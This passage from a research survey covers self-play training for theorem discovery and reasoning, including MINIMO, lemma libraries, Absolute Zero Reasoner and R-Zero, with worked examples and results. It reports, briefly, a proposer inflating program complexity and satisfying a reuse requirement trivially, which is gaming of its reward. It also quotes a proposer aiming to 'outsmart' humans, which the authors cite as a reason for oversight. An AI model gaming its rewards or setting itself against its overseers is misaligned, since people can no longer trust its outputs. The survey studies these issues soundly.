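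Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give an even simpler case of growth without insight. Their procedure joins every pair of k provable propositions with "and", then repeats this on the results. Ignoring small corrections, the number of new statements grows from k to k² to k⁴, and the length of each statement doubles at each step. With k = 3, the third repetition produces about 6,561 statements, each containing eight of the original propositions, counting repeats. All of them are provable, but none adds any information to the original three.

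### Why a prover needs lemmas

Mathematicians prove a lemma once and then use it in later proofs. MINIMO cannot store the theorems it has proved and apply them as single steps, so every new search starts from the axioms. It does train on these theorems, which may make it better at finding similar proofs.

The usual way to prove a + b = b + a from the two addition rules is to first prove 0 + n = n and S(m) + n = S(m + n), each by induction, and then use both in a third induction. A person who has these lemmas can reuse them in many later proofs, but a prover without a library has to repeat the same arguments in each proof that depends on them.

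Without stored lemmas, proof length can grow exponentially. Suppose that the first theorem takes one step to prove, and that each later proof applies the previous theorem twice, to different expressions, then combines the results in one more step. With stored lemmas, each later theorem takes three steps, so proving the first ten takes 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 steps. Without them, each application requires repeating the previous theorem's full proof, so the lengths are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The tenth theorem alone takes 1,023 steps. If each search expansion adds at most one step, MINIMO could not finish that proof within its limit of 1,000 expansions, even if the network chose correctly every time.

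The prover's search budget limits which conjectures can be both hard and provable. A deep theorem that depends on several layers of lemmas exceeds the budget, so it is never labeled hard. A shallow theorem with a few more copies of e can still be proved, and its proof becomes less likely with every added step. Among the statements that the prover can finish, longer ones are the easiest way to obtain a low log-likelihood, so the conjecturer produces clutter even though clutter itself is not rewarded.

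Storing lemmas would let the prover reach deeper theorems, and some cluttered theorems would no longer look hard. If the library contained the fact that e(e(ex)) = x, most of the work in the group example would become one step. Clutter in a form that the library does not cover could still make a theorem look hard, but the prover would no longer have to repeat the same routine argument each time.

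### An agent that keeps 38 theorems

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, built an agent that starts from axioms and does keep lemmas. It works only in propositional logic, with three axioms and a single rule called modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

Ax1: A → (B → A)

Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

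Ax3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The agent builds a proof on a stack, a list of formulas that it changes only at one end. One action adds an axiom to the stack. Another applies modus ponens to the top two formulas, substituting for their variables so that the rule applies, and replaces them with the result. Proving A → A takes five actions: Ax1, Ax1, Ax2 and then modus ponens twice.

Whenever only one formula remains on the stack, the agent has proved it, whatever the original goal was. Ota and colleagues add that formula to a collection of goals for later searches and train the network on the actions that led to it. This is close to MINIMO's relabelling, but here it supplies every goal, and no separate network writes conjectures. Like Alice in the early navigation experiments, the agent sets only tasks it has already carried out once, so it never searches for a proof of a false statement.

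After each generation of training, the method chooses theorems for the library. It first removes special cases. For example, (A → B) → (A → B) is unnecessary if the collection contains A → A. It then prefers theorems that the current network has trouble proving again. For a theorem that served as a goal n times and that the agent proved m of those times, the estimated chance of success is

p̂ = (m + 1)/(n + 2)

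A theorem with no successes in three attempts scores 0.2, while one with no successes in 98 attempts scores 0.01 and gets priority. Most proposers get no reward for a statement with a solve rate of zero. Here the agent already has a proof, so repeated failure is a reason to store the theorem.

The agent added 20 theorems after the first generation, then 10, 5, 2 and 1, for a total of 38. Each became a new action that puts the whole theorem on the stack. Because this changed the set of actions, Ota and colleagues trained a new network from scratch in each generation. MINIMO instead carries its experience forward in its network and doesn't keep theorems as tools.

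An example shows how much a library can shorten a proof. Take the goal A → (¬A → B), which means that anything follows from a contradiction. The library contains two relevant theorems:

Thm1: ¬A → (A → B)

Thm2: (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

Thm1 is the goal with its two assumptions in the opposite order. Thm2 is the second axiom with an extra assumption D. Applying Thm2 to Thm1, with D set to A, gives A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)). Ax2 turns this into (A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B)). Since A → (¬A → A) is a case of Ax1, one more use of modus ponens gives the goal.

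This proof takes seven actions, four to put formulas on the stack and three to apply modus ponens. Ota and colleagues allowed at most seven actions in one episode. Each of the two library theorems has its own seven-action proof from the axioms, so the same argument written out in full would take 19 actions and exceed the limit. Reusing theorems also lets proofs in later generations depend on more axioms. A first-generation proof can use at most four axioms. A second-generation proof can use four theorems that each depend on four axioms, or 16 in total, and by the sixth generation the maximum is 4⁶, or 4,096.

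The agent found tens of thousands of theorems, and the number increased over the generations. Ota and colleagues point out that a large number does not make the theorems meaningful, so they compared them with the 30 textbook problems in MINIMO's appendix. The agent had proved nine of them (30%). GPT-5, the strongest language model they tested, solved about 23% at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison is uneven because the model had one attempt at each problem, while the agent had taken up to 8.6 million steps and could count any theorem it found along the way. The agent's result also can't be compared directly with MINIMO's curves because the two systems use different formal rules.

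A more informative test gave the 38 theorems to language models that had played no part in discovering them. Success rates improved for GPT-4o and for GPT-5 at each of its reasoning settings. At the highest setting, GPT-5 had failed to prove A → (¬A → B), but it succeeded with the library, using both Thm1 and Thm2. Thm1 is easy to recognize as useful, but Thm2 shows that a statement's appearance is a poor guide to whether it will make a good lemma. Thm2 looks like an axiom with a pointless addition, rather like the extra copies of e in MINIMO's theorem, yet it lets a prover apply the second axiom to a proved statement and then add an assumption to the result in two actions instead of four.

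### Testing whether a lemma is useful

*Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (2025) presents UseFor, a framework that adds a library to MINIMO. It trains a model from scratch in MINIMO's three subjects and tests each theorem for usefulness in two ways: whether later proofs reuse it, and whether having it makes other proofs more likely under the model. The second test can detect some help that a count of reuses would miss. For example, a lemma that raises the probability of a proof from 0.001 to 0.01 improves the search's chance of finding that proof, even if the lemma has not yet led to a success.

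The evaluation also measured a lemma's usefulness by how often the system used it in its own proofs (intrinsic usefulness) and by a language model's judgement (extrinsic usefulness). The trained system produced many theorems that did well on both measures. However, a system that writes a long series of similar statements might reuse its lemmas often without learning anything of wider value, and a language model may prefer statements that resemble textbook theorems. Partly in response, Ota and colleagues tested whether the lemmas helped another prover.

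Choosing lemmas by their expected usefulness predates these agents. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) applied the idea to two large libraries of human-written formal proofs. Such proofs contain millions of small intermediate results, but their writers name and reuse only a tiny fraction. Kaliszyk and Urban estimated which of the others would help in future proofs and made up to millions of them available to automated provers. The provers then proved significantly more new theorems, provided that a learned filter selected the relevant lemmas for each theorem.

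That filter is necessary because every stored lemma adds a choice at each step. Ota and colleagues' agent begins with four actions and ends with 42. If every action were allowed in every position, the number of possible seven-action sequences would rise from 16,384 to about 230 billion. The agent can reach many more theorems within seven actions, but if it chose at random, it would be much less likely to find a particular short proof. A useful library therefore has to stay small or come with a good way to search it.

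Some systems may not use their libraries. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems based on language models that build libraries for mathematics. LEGO-Prover stores formal lemmas and TroVE stores short programs. Both had reportedly become more accurate after building their libraries, but reuse was extremely rare in both. Further experiments suggested that most of the gain came from letting the models correct their own mistakes and from taking the most common of several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) also questions whether LEGO-Prover's lemmas contribute much.

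These findings mean that an increase in accuracy after adding a library is weak evidence that the library helped. They are consistent with the example from propositional logic, where the lemmas appear in the finished proofs. Language models already know many standard lemmas, and competition problems vary so much that a stored result may never be needed again. In a system with three axioms and one rule, however, even a simple rearrangement of assumptions takes several steps, so the same few lemmas can help repeatedly.

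### Procedures and definitions

A library can also store procedures, such as "collect the terms containing x on one side", that no single theorem expresses. *Peano* studied such procedures in five sections of beginning algebra from the teaching site Khan Academy. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025) compared Peano's method for extracting procedures from proofs with a newer one, TacMiner. TacMiner found about three times as many procedures, and they applied 2,430 times across the test proofs, compared with 842 times for Peano's.

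A procedure that removed every unnecessary identity element would make MINIMO's group theorem almost immediate. Adding a fourth or a fortieth e would then add no work for the prover, so the longer statement would no longer count as harder. Such a procedure can cover every pattern of this kind, not just the one covered by a lemma such as e(e(ex)) = x.

Definitions shorten statements, just as lemmas shorten proofs. MINIMO's conjectures can use only the vocabulary of the axioms, so to say that p is prime, a conjecture would have to state in full that p is greater than 1 and that whenever ab = p, either a or b equals 1. A theorem about the sum of two primes would contain this condition twice. The conjecturer builds statements one choice at a time, so it is very unlikely to write the condition once by chance, and even less likely to write it twice. If "prime" were defined, each use would take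 only one choice.

Barkeshli and colleagues, who cite MINIMO as an inspiration, list ten criteria for an agent that discovers mathematics on its own. MINIMO meets two of them by proposing theorems and producing proofs that a program can check. It does not propose new definitions or accumulate results to build on. Another criterion is that new theorems be hard to prove from what the agent already knows. The group theorem does poorly on this criterion if the agent already knows the rule for removing identities.

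*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fermat, an environment in which an agent can create new concepts as well as prove theorems. Unlike in MINIMO, the agent has to choose which concepts to pursue. It can invent them without limit and most will lead nowhere, so much of the paper is about how to score their interestingness.

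### Starting from existing mathematics

Other recent systems grow libraries from mathematics that people have already written. MathlibLemma (Liu et al., 2026) uses language models to find, formalize and prove facts that mathematicians take for granted but that Lean's main library, Mathlib, does not contain. Mathlib's existing contents and the models' training help the system identify what is missing, whereas an agent with only axioms has no way to recognize a gap.

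*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model writes conjectures, proves them in Lean and uses earlier proofs as examples for later ones. The loop rediscovered a research-level theorem, far beyond anything reported for MINIMO. The paper calls the propositions it highlights "relatively natural to conjecture", and a pretrained model could have learned what is natural from the large amount of mathematics in its training data. The result shows that such a model can make substantial progress by storing and reusing proofs, but not how much of that progress an agent could make starting from the axioms alone.

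## Reasoning tasks from zero external data

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) starts from a pretrained language model and makes all its own training problems. It writes short Python programs, turns them into puzzles and practises solving them. A single network proposes and solves the puzzles, with different instructions for each role. Zhao and colleagues then tested whether this practice had made the model better at programming and mathematics problems that people had written.

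### Three puzzles from one program

Each task comes from a triplet, which consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Hiding part of the triplet makes a puzzle. One program from the paper takes a list of numbers, replaces each number according to a fixed table and adds up the results:

0 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 1, 3 → 0, 4 → 4

The list [4, 1] becomes 4 and 3, so the output is 7. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the list and must predict the 7. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the 7 and must find an input that produces it. The verifier runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any that produces 7, so [4, 1] and [2, 2, 0, 1] are both correct. In an induction task, the solver gets some inputs with their outputs, plus a short message, and must write the program.

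The proposer never has to produce the answer, because Python computes the output. An abduction task is much easier to set than to solve, because setting it only requires running the program once, while finding an input that gives the output may take many guesses.

### From proposal to reward

Zhao and colleagues show how the replacement program became an induction task. The proposer received the program and wrote ten inputs, starting with [0], [1, 2, 3], [4, 1], [2, 1, 0] and [3, 0, 2, 4]. Python returned 2, 4, 7, 6 and 7 for these five, and the solver sees these input-output pairs as examples. The other five pairs stay hidden for testing. In its message, the proposer invited the solver to work out the rule but gave no hints.

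Suppose the solver guesses that the program adds a fixed value for each number, and calls these values a₀ to a₄. The five examples then give five equations:

a₀ = 2

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 4

a₄ + a₁ = 7

a₂ + a₁ + a₀ = 6

a₃ + a₀ + a₂ + a₄ = 7

Since a₀ = 2, the fourth equation gives a₁ + a₂ = 4, and the second then gives a₃ = 0. The remaining equations have only one solution, a₁ = 3, a₂ = 1 and a₄ = 4. The examples therefore determine the whole table if the solver has guessed the form of the rule. A program that only stored the five examples would fail on the hidden input [1, 1, 1], whose answer is 9.

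AZR measures a task's difficulty by sampling eight attempts at it. If three succeed, the proposer's learnability reward is 5/8. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that fails AZR's checks also counts as badly formatted and earns −1. A valid task that is far too easy earns zero, so the proposer scores higher with a useless program that runs than with one that doesn't run.

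AZR then subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, calculating both separately for each of the six combinations of role and task type. If 60% of the induction answers in a batch are correct and the rest are wrong but well formatted, the average is 0.4. A correct answer then has an advantage of about +0.82 and a wrong one about −1.22. Because the average covers many problems, a correct answer changes the parameters even when every attempt at that problem succeeds, unlike in the methods described earlier. These changes cancel over many samples, because making one correct response more likely makes the others less likely, but they add noise to training.

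Another induction task in the paper has a far more helpful message, an instruction to sort the list, multiply each element by a number that depends on its position and add up the products. The solver only has to translate it into Python. The solver's written reasoning contained arithmetic errors and suggested that the given outputs might be wrong, but the verifier checks only the program, which was correct.

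### Checks, past tasks and the seed

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a new program with one input. AZR accepts it if the program returns something, runs without errors, uses no banned modules and gives the same output on two runs. The banned modules include those for random numbers and dates, as well as two for cryptographic hashing, which would have made it easy to write tasks like the scrambled string described above. Two runs cannot prove that a program always gives the same output, but Zhao and colleagues stopped at two to save computation.

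Each valid triplet goes into a buffer, even if the proposer received no reward for it. When the proposer writes a deduction or abduction task, its prompt includes six past triplets chosen at random and an instruction to produce something different. The buffer also supplies old tasks when a batch contains too few valid new ones.

The only human-written program in the buffer was the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. From this seed, the pretrained model wrote 256 initial triplets before training began. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model could have started without the seed. They list 500 training steps with 192 proposals each, or 96,000 proposals in a full run.

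Zhao and colleagues did, however, describe in some detail what a good task should look like. Their prompts call for "deep algorithmic reasoning" and for programs that track changing values over several steps. The prompts also compare the task to an I.Q. test and suggest topics such as trees, graphs, recursion, dynamic programming and backtracking. So when AZR proposed dynamic programming problems, as the paper reports, it was partly following instructions.

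### Results in 2025

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the programming and mathematics averages. They compared AZR with systems that apply reinforcement learning directly to curated problems, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and AceCoder-Rule. The table shows the main comparisons, all based on versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models.

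| Starting model | Further training | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AZR | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder-Rule, 22,000 coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 57,000 problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

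In the paper's headline result, AZR scored 50.4 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best system trained on human problems, scored 48.6, but the two started from different models. When AZR started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, as Open-Reasoner-Zero did, it scored 46.8. On the same starting model, then, training on self-made puzzles came close to training on a large set of human problems but did not beat it.

The coder model's average gain of 15.2 points in mathematics is more surprising, because AZR practised only on Python puzzles. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 0.65 points for systems trained on human coding problems. Most of those systems started from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions and scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. AZR's gain is more than three times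 either of these, but the gap is smaller than in the paper's comparison.

Some of the benchmarks are small. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, and the coder model's rise from 6.7% to 20% on the 2024 papers means it solved six problems instead of two. But the model also improved from 54.0% to 72.6% on a set of 500 problems, so a few lucky answers cannot explain the whole gain. Part of it may come from learning to write out a full solution and state the answer in the expected format, which pretrained models often fail to do.

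Larger coder models gained more. The overall scores of those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 16.0 to 19.2, and reached 20.5 when trained on 8,500 human mathematics problems instead.

### How much did learning to pose problems contribute?

Zhao and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They used the plain 7B model, which gained 7.0 points from the full method.

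| Version | Code | Mathematics | Overall | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 | 100% |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 | 80% |
| No past tasks in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 57% |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 57% |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 | 50% |

Without any training for the proposer role, the model scored 1.4 points lower but kept four fifths of the gain. Removing past tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the score by 3.0 points. Showing the proposer six random past tasks and asking for something different therefore helped more than rewarding it for difficulty. The table gives one score for each version and doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary, so the 1.4-point difference could be partly chance.

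The ablation removes only the proposer's reward. The proposer shares its network with the solver, so its output could still change as the solver learned, and the buffer and the prompt stayed in place. The ablation does not show how well a frozen proposer would have worked, or a fixed set of puzzles written by the pretrained model at the start.

Other experiments suggest that the exact reward matters little. Zhao and colleagues added bonuses for complex programs and for programs unlike those in the prompt, and saw no significant difference in performance. The alternative reward formula that Chae and colleagues tried, described earlier, also made little difference.

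Changing the text of the tasks had larger effects. Proposers often wrote comments explaining what a program did, and some programs contained variables that gave away the answer. Zhao and colleagues deleted the comments to make the tasks harder, and performance dropped significantly. Deleting the variables also lowered performance, so they kept both the comments and the variables. They suggest that comments can make an impossible task solvable, and that a solver may learn something from reasoning toward an answer it can already see.

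Several attempts to improve the tasks made no clear difference. In one, the solver also had to predict which error a faulty program would produce. In another, about half of the new programs had to use earlier ones, so that difficulty would increase over time. The model often satisfied this requirement by calling the old program and returning its result unchanged. Starting from human-written programs on LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, improved coding performance at first, but it then levelled off at about the same point as in the standard version, and mathematics performance was lower.

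In their conclusion, Chae and colleagues call the proposer "the critical component for improvement". It is easier to defend the claim that having a proposer is critical than the claim that training one is. A solver needs varied tasks it can learn from, and in AZR a well-prompted pretrained model could already provide most of these tasks.

### More complex programs

Zhao and colleagues tracked two measures of program complexity. One scores how hard the branches and loops are to follow, and the other, the Halstead measure, is based on counts of operators and the values they act on. They measured variety by how many edits would turn a new program into the examples in its prompt, and by how rare its answer was among all earlier answers. All these measures rose during training, although the reward didn't include them.

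Some of the added complexity was unnecessary. When the proposer and the induction solver wrote programs that did the same thing, the proposer's scored 0.27 higher on average for complexity. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer often makes code more convoluted to increase the difficulty. But the gap is small, since a single extra branch or loop adds at least one point.

One published abduction task is convoluted in a way that a complexity score would not show. The proposer introduced it as a puzzle about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list. The program fills a four-by-four grid in a zigzag pattern, but it uses only the list's length, not its contents. A comment near the end describes changing the prime and even numbers, but the program leaves every number as it is. The solver has to find a list that produces the 16 numbers in the output. Any list of 20 items is correct,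 including 20 zeros, while the natural guess of 16 items gives the wrong numbers. Finding an answer takes some calculation, but much of what makes the task look like a matrix problem has no effect on the answer.

In a run starting from Llama 3.1 8B, the proposer wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues cite this as a reason for continued human oversight.

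### Comparison with training on human problems

Chae and colleagues tried to distinguish new skills from ones that the starting model already had but seldom used. They tested the 3B and 7B coder models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

Training can make a model more reliable on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in 0.5%. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 11% to about 45%. With 200 attempts per problem, both versions almost certainly solve A, but the chance of solving B at least once falls from 98% to 63%.

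Chae and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern. AZR did better than its starting model at small k and worse at large k, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Earlier studies had found a clearer loss at large k after reinforcement learning on human-provided problems. Chae and colleagues suggest that AZR's changing supply of tasks may preserve more of the model's range.

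They also give a theoretical argument that self-play cannot take AZR beyond its starting model. Training only adjusts the probabilities of responses that the model has sampled, so a response whose probability is exactly zero can never appear. This holds for the simplified update in their proof, but a language model gives almost every sequence of words a nonzero probability. For such cases, their weaker bound lets the total probability of very unlikely responses grow by at most a constant factor in each step. If that factor were 1.05, 500 steps would allow growth by a factor of about 40 billion. The proof also treats each question separately, whereas training a neural network on one question changes its responses to others. The pass@k results are therefore better evidence of a limit than the theorem, though they cover only two small models.

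In other respects, self-play looked much like ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's choice of words became less varied during training, which Chae and colleagues call entropy collapse. The decline was slower when they didn't train the proposer role. They also found that about 46% of the 7B model's parameters had exactly the same value before and after training. That share was lower than in models trained by reinforcement learning on human problems and higher than in models trained to imitate written solutions. The comparison models were public ones trained by other groups, so differences in data and training length may explain part of the gap.

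### A rerun in which the proposer fell behind

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran AZR's public code on the plain Qwen2.5-3B for nine iterations. In abduction tasks, the solver's average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, while the proposer's fell from −0.15 to −0.46. If these averages follow AZR's reward rules, the solver answered at least 96% of the tasks correctly by the end, and at least 46% of the proposals must have failed the checks, because a valid proposal never scores below zero. The proposer mostly produced invalid programs or tasks that were too easy, although its reward should have discouraged both.

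This was a single run with a small model. Zhao and colleagues had also seen their 3B model level off while the larger ones kept improving, so the problem may be less severe at 7B and above. The other task types in the rerun did not show the same steady decline. The induction proposer's average reward rose from −0.78 to −0.33.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much reusable structure a model could learn from each iteration's tasks, a quantity called epiplexity. It fluctuated instead of growing, and they conclude that a rising reward does not guarantee better training material. For induction, however, the estimates jumped between two levels, about 76,000 and 460,000 bits. The method takes its value from whichever pass through the data gives the lowest total description length, so a small change in the data could change which pass is used. Some of the jumps may therefore come from the measurement,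 which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is new and not yet widely validated.

Other researchers have since applied AZR beyond short puzzles. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) adapts it as a baseline for repairing software repositories, in which the model proposes its own repair tasks and the reward comes from running the code.

### Three meanings of "zero data"

"Zero data" can mean that nobody supplies the tasks, that nobody supplies the answers, or that the system has never learned from human text. AZR is given no tasks except the identity function, and Python computes the answers, but its base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama, were pretrained on human code and prose. MINIMO starts from a randomly initialized network and learns from no human text, although people wrote its axioms. Like AZR, R-Zero starts from a pretrained model without supplied tasks or answers, but it has no exact checker to replace the missing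 answers.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes AZR as "fully zero-data" in a discussion where both roles start from the same pretrained model. The label is fair when comparing AZR with systems such as Open-Reasoner-Zero, since both inherit the same pretraining but only Open-Reasoner-Zero then trains on thousands of curated problems. The label would be misleading if taken to mean that the model learned to reason without human examples.

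Human problems also influenced AZR indirectly, through benchmark results that helped people decide what the system would practise. Zhao and colleagues left out the error-prediction task because it needed more computation and didn't noticeably improve later performance. This decision didn't involve training any model on the benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues argue that practice can help even when the starting model already contains everything the proposer and solver know, because setting tasks and solving them draw on that pretrained knowledge in different ways. A model may write a program easily but be poor at working backwards from the program's output, and practice can turn the first ability into the second. Python also supplies the exact result of each program, which the model did not have. Liu and colleagues expect such a closed loop to run out of useful material eventually, and recommend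 letting the proposer look for new information outside it.

### Why the tasks look sensible

AZR's reward does not favour sensible tasks over strange ones of the same difficulty, yet many of the published examples look like exercises from a programming course. The simplest explanation is that the model's pretraining data included many such exercises and its prompt listed typical topics.

One deduction task supports this explanation. Its program finds the longest stretch of a list that contains at most k different values, a standard interview exercise that usually uses strings of letters. AZR's version takes a list of whole numbers, but its variables still have names such as "end_char" and "char_freq", where "char" is short for "character". The model had probably adapted a familiar solution. The pretrained model also wrote the first 256 triplets before receiving any reward, and the version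 without proposer training kept most of the gain.

Pretraining is not the only influence on the tasks, since they became more complex and varied during training. Unlike R-Zero, AZR has no penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, so nothing in the reward would stop its tasks from becoming stranger over a longer run. The larger gains with Qwen than with Llama suggest that the starting model matters a great deal, but don't show whether it matters for posing problems or for solving them.

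A direct test would train identical new solvers on tasks from different sources: a trained AZR proposer, the same model before self-play, and a program generator not trained on human code. The new solvers would need to have similar solve rates on tasks from each source. If the first two sources worked equally well, training the proposer would have added little beyond adjusting the difficulty. If the generator did just as well, the tasks would not need to resemble human exercises. Another test would remove the list of suggested topics from the prompts and use a model whose pretraining data is public. Researchers could then search that data for close matches to the proposed tasks and check whether later tasks had fewer close matches than the first 256.

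## Answers that no exact checker confirms

Zhao and colleagues based Absolute Zero's tasks on programs because Python can check the answers. Many mathematical questions are written in ordinary prose, and no program can read one and confirm its answer. A system that practises on these questions usually has to take its answers from a language model, which is sometimes wrong.

### Four properties of a problem

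A problem can be well-formed without having a definite answer. For example, "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 cm. What is its area?" has no single answer, because the area could be anything up to 25 cm². The question "What does this program print?" may also have no single answer, because Python may print a set of words in a different order each time it starts.

A problem can also have a definite answer that the system cannot check. For example, there are 12,988,816 ways to cover a chessboard with dominoes, and a program can count them. A system of only language models has no such program to run, so it cannot check its answer.

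Even a checkable problem can enter training with a wrong answer. Suppose a system stores the solver's most frequent answer to 17 × 24 without checking it. If that answer is 398, training will reward 398, even though the correct answer is 408. Researchers call the stored answer a label, or a pseudo-label when a model supplied it.

### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same pretrained model and trains one as the challenger and the other as the solver. The challenger trains first, while the solver stays fixed. R-Zero prompts the challenger for a new competition-style problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, along with its answer. The solver then answers the question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, even if the challenger gave a different one. If the solver gives 12 five times, 15 three times, and 9 and 20 once each,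 the label is 12 and the agreement is 5/10. Under the formula given earlier, this agreement gives the challenger the highest possible reward, before any penalty for repetition.

The challenger then stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero keeps those for which three to seven of ten answers match. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, with a reward of one for an answer that matches the label and zero for any other. The next round begins with the new solver.

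The rectangle question would probably get scattered answers, so the filter would drop it. But the filter also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, even though their labels are the most likely to be correct. With an exact checker, a hard problem can have as reliable an answer as an easy one, but in R-Zero, questions that are harder for the solver usually have less reliable labels.

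### Better scores from worse labels

Three rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by 6.5 points, 5.5 of them in the first round. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 49.2 to 54.7, and two models derived from Llama gained less, 2.7 and 2.1 points. When an untrained challenger wrote the questions, the 4B and 8B Qwen models reached only 44.4 and 51.9, according to results Huang and colleagues published on the project's website. So training the challenger seems to have helped more here than in Absolute Zero.

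The table shows the 4B model over four rounds. Huang and colleagues estimated how many labels were correct by comparing them with answers from two stronger language models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Round | Mathematics score | Labels correct, judged by GPT-4o | Labels correct, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
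| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

The judges can be wrong too, and their estimates for the third round differ by 14 points, but both show a steady decline. The solver still kept improving until the third round, probably in part because a vote is more accurate than a single answer. On a sample of third-round questions, the solvers from the three rounds matched GPT-4o's answers between 45% and 50.5% of the time, while the voted labels matched 63% of the time. A solver that learned to give the voted answer would therefore improve on average, even though more than a third of the labels were wrong.

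The solver from the first round answered 59% of first-round questions correctly but only 47% of third-round ones. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions got harder, although a growing share of ambiguous questions would also lower the solver's accuracy.

The 4B model's score fell in the fourth round but stayed above its starting point. A 0.6B model had peaked after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving when 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single error rate triggers the decline. They suspect that training a model only on data it generates also makes its outputs less varied or amplifies its biases.

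Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Its score peaked at 47.3 in the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, while the share of correct labels dropped from 63% to 34%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may be overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but Python computes its answers, so overconfidence cannot affect them.

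Other comparisons in the R-Zero paper need some care. One table gives the 4B model's final mathematics score as 49.9, against 46.4 for Absolute Zero and about 50.6 for training on human-labelled problems. R-Zero was trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on programs, so the gap between them doesn't show that voted labels are better than executed ones. The abstract also reports a gain of 7.54 points in general reasoning. That figure matches an average on the website that includes the mathematics score and uses a starting score of 37.4 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Elsewhere the paper gives that starting score as 50.6, which makes the average gain on the three non-mathematical tests 4.8 points.

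### Six wrong answers out of ten

Suppose the challenger writes, "A shop raises the price of a $100 coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now?" The correct answer is $96, because the cut is 20% of $120. The solver tends to treat the two changes as cancelling. It answers $100 six times and $96 four times, so the label is the majority answer, $100. With agreement of 0.6, the challenger receives a reward of 0.8 and the question passes the filter.

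During training the solver makes five new attempts, and three give the wrong answer, $100. The wrong answers get a positive advantage and the correct ones a negative advantage, so training makes the mistake more likely. If its probability rises from 60% to 75%, the chance that $100 wins an outright majority of ten new answers rises from 63% to 92%. If eight or more of those answers agree, the filter drops the question, and the solver stops training on it without the error being corrected.

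Collecting more answers would not help. At the original 60%, $100 would win a vote among 100 answers about 97% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows more generally that continued training on the majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. If the solver had answered $96 six times, the same process would have taught it the right method.

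This calculation assumes the solver trains only on the coat question. In practice, each training step combines many questions, all of which change the same parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and they estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

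Whether the errors push the model in the same direction matters more. Wilson and colleagues compared updates from faulty rewards with updates from correct ones, using a cosine corrected for sampling noise. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left it at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule that penalized long correct responses and rewarded short incorrect ones reduced it to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the model was moving slightly away from correct answers. Errors from majority votes behaved like the random ones.

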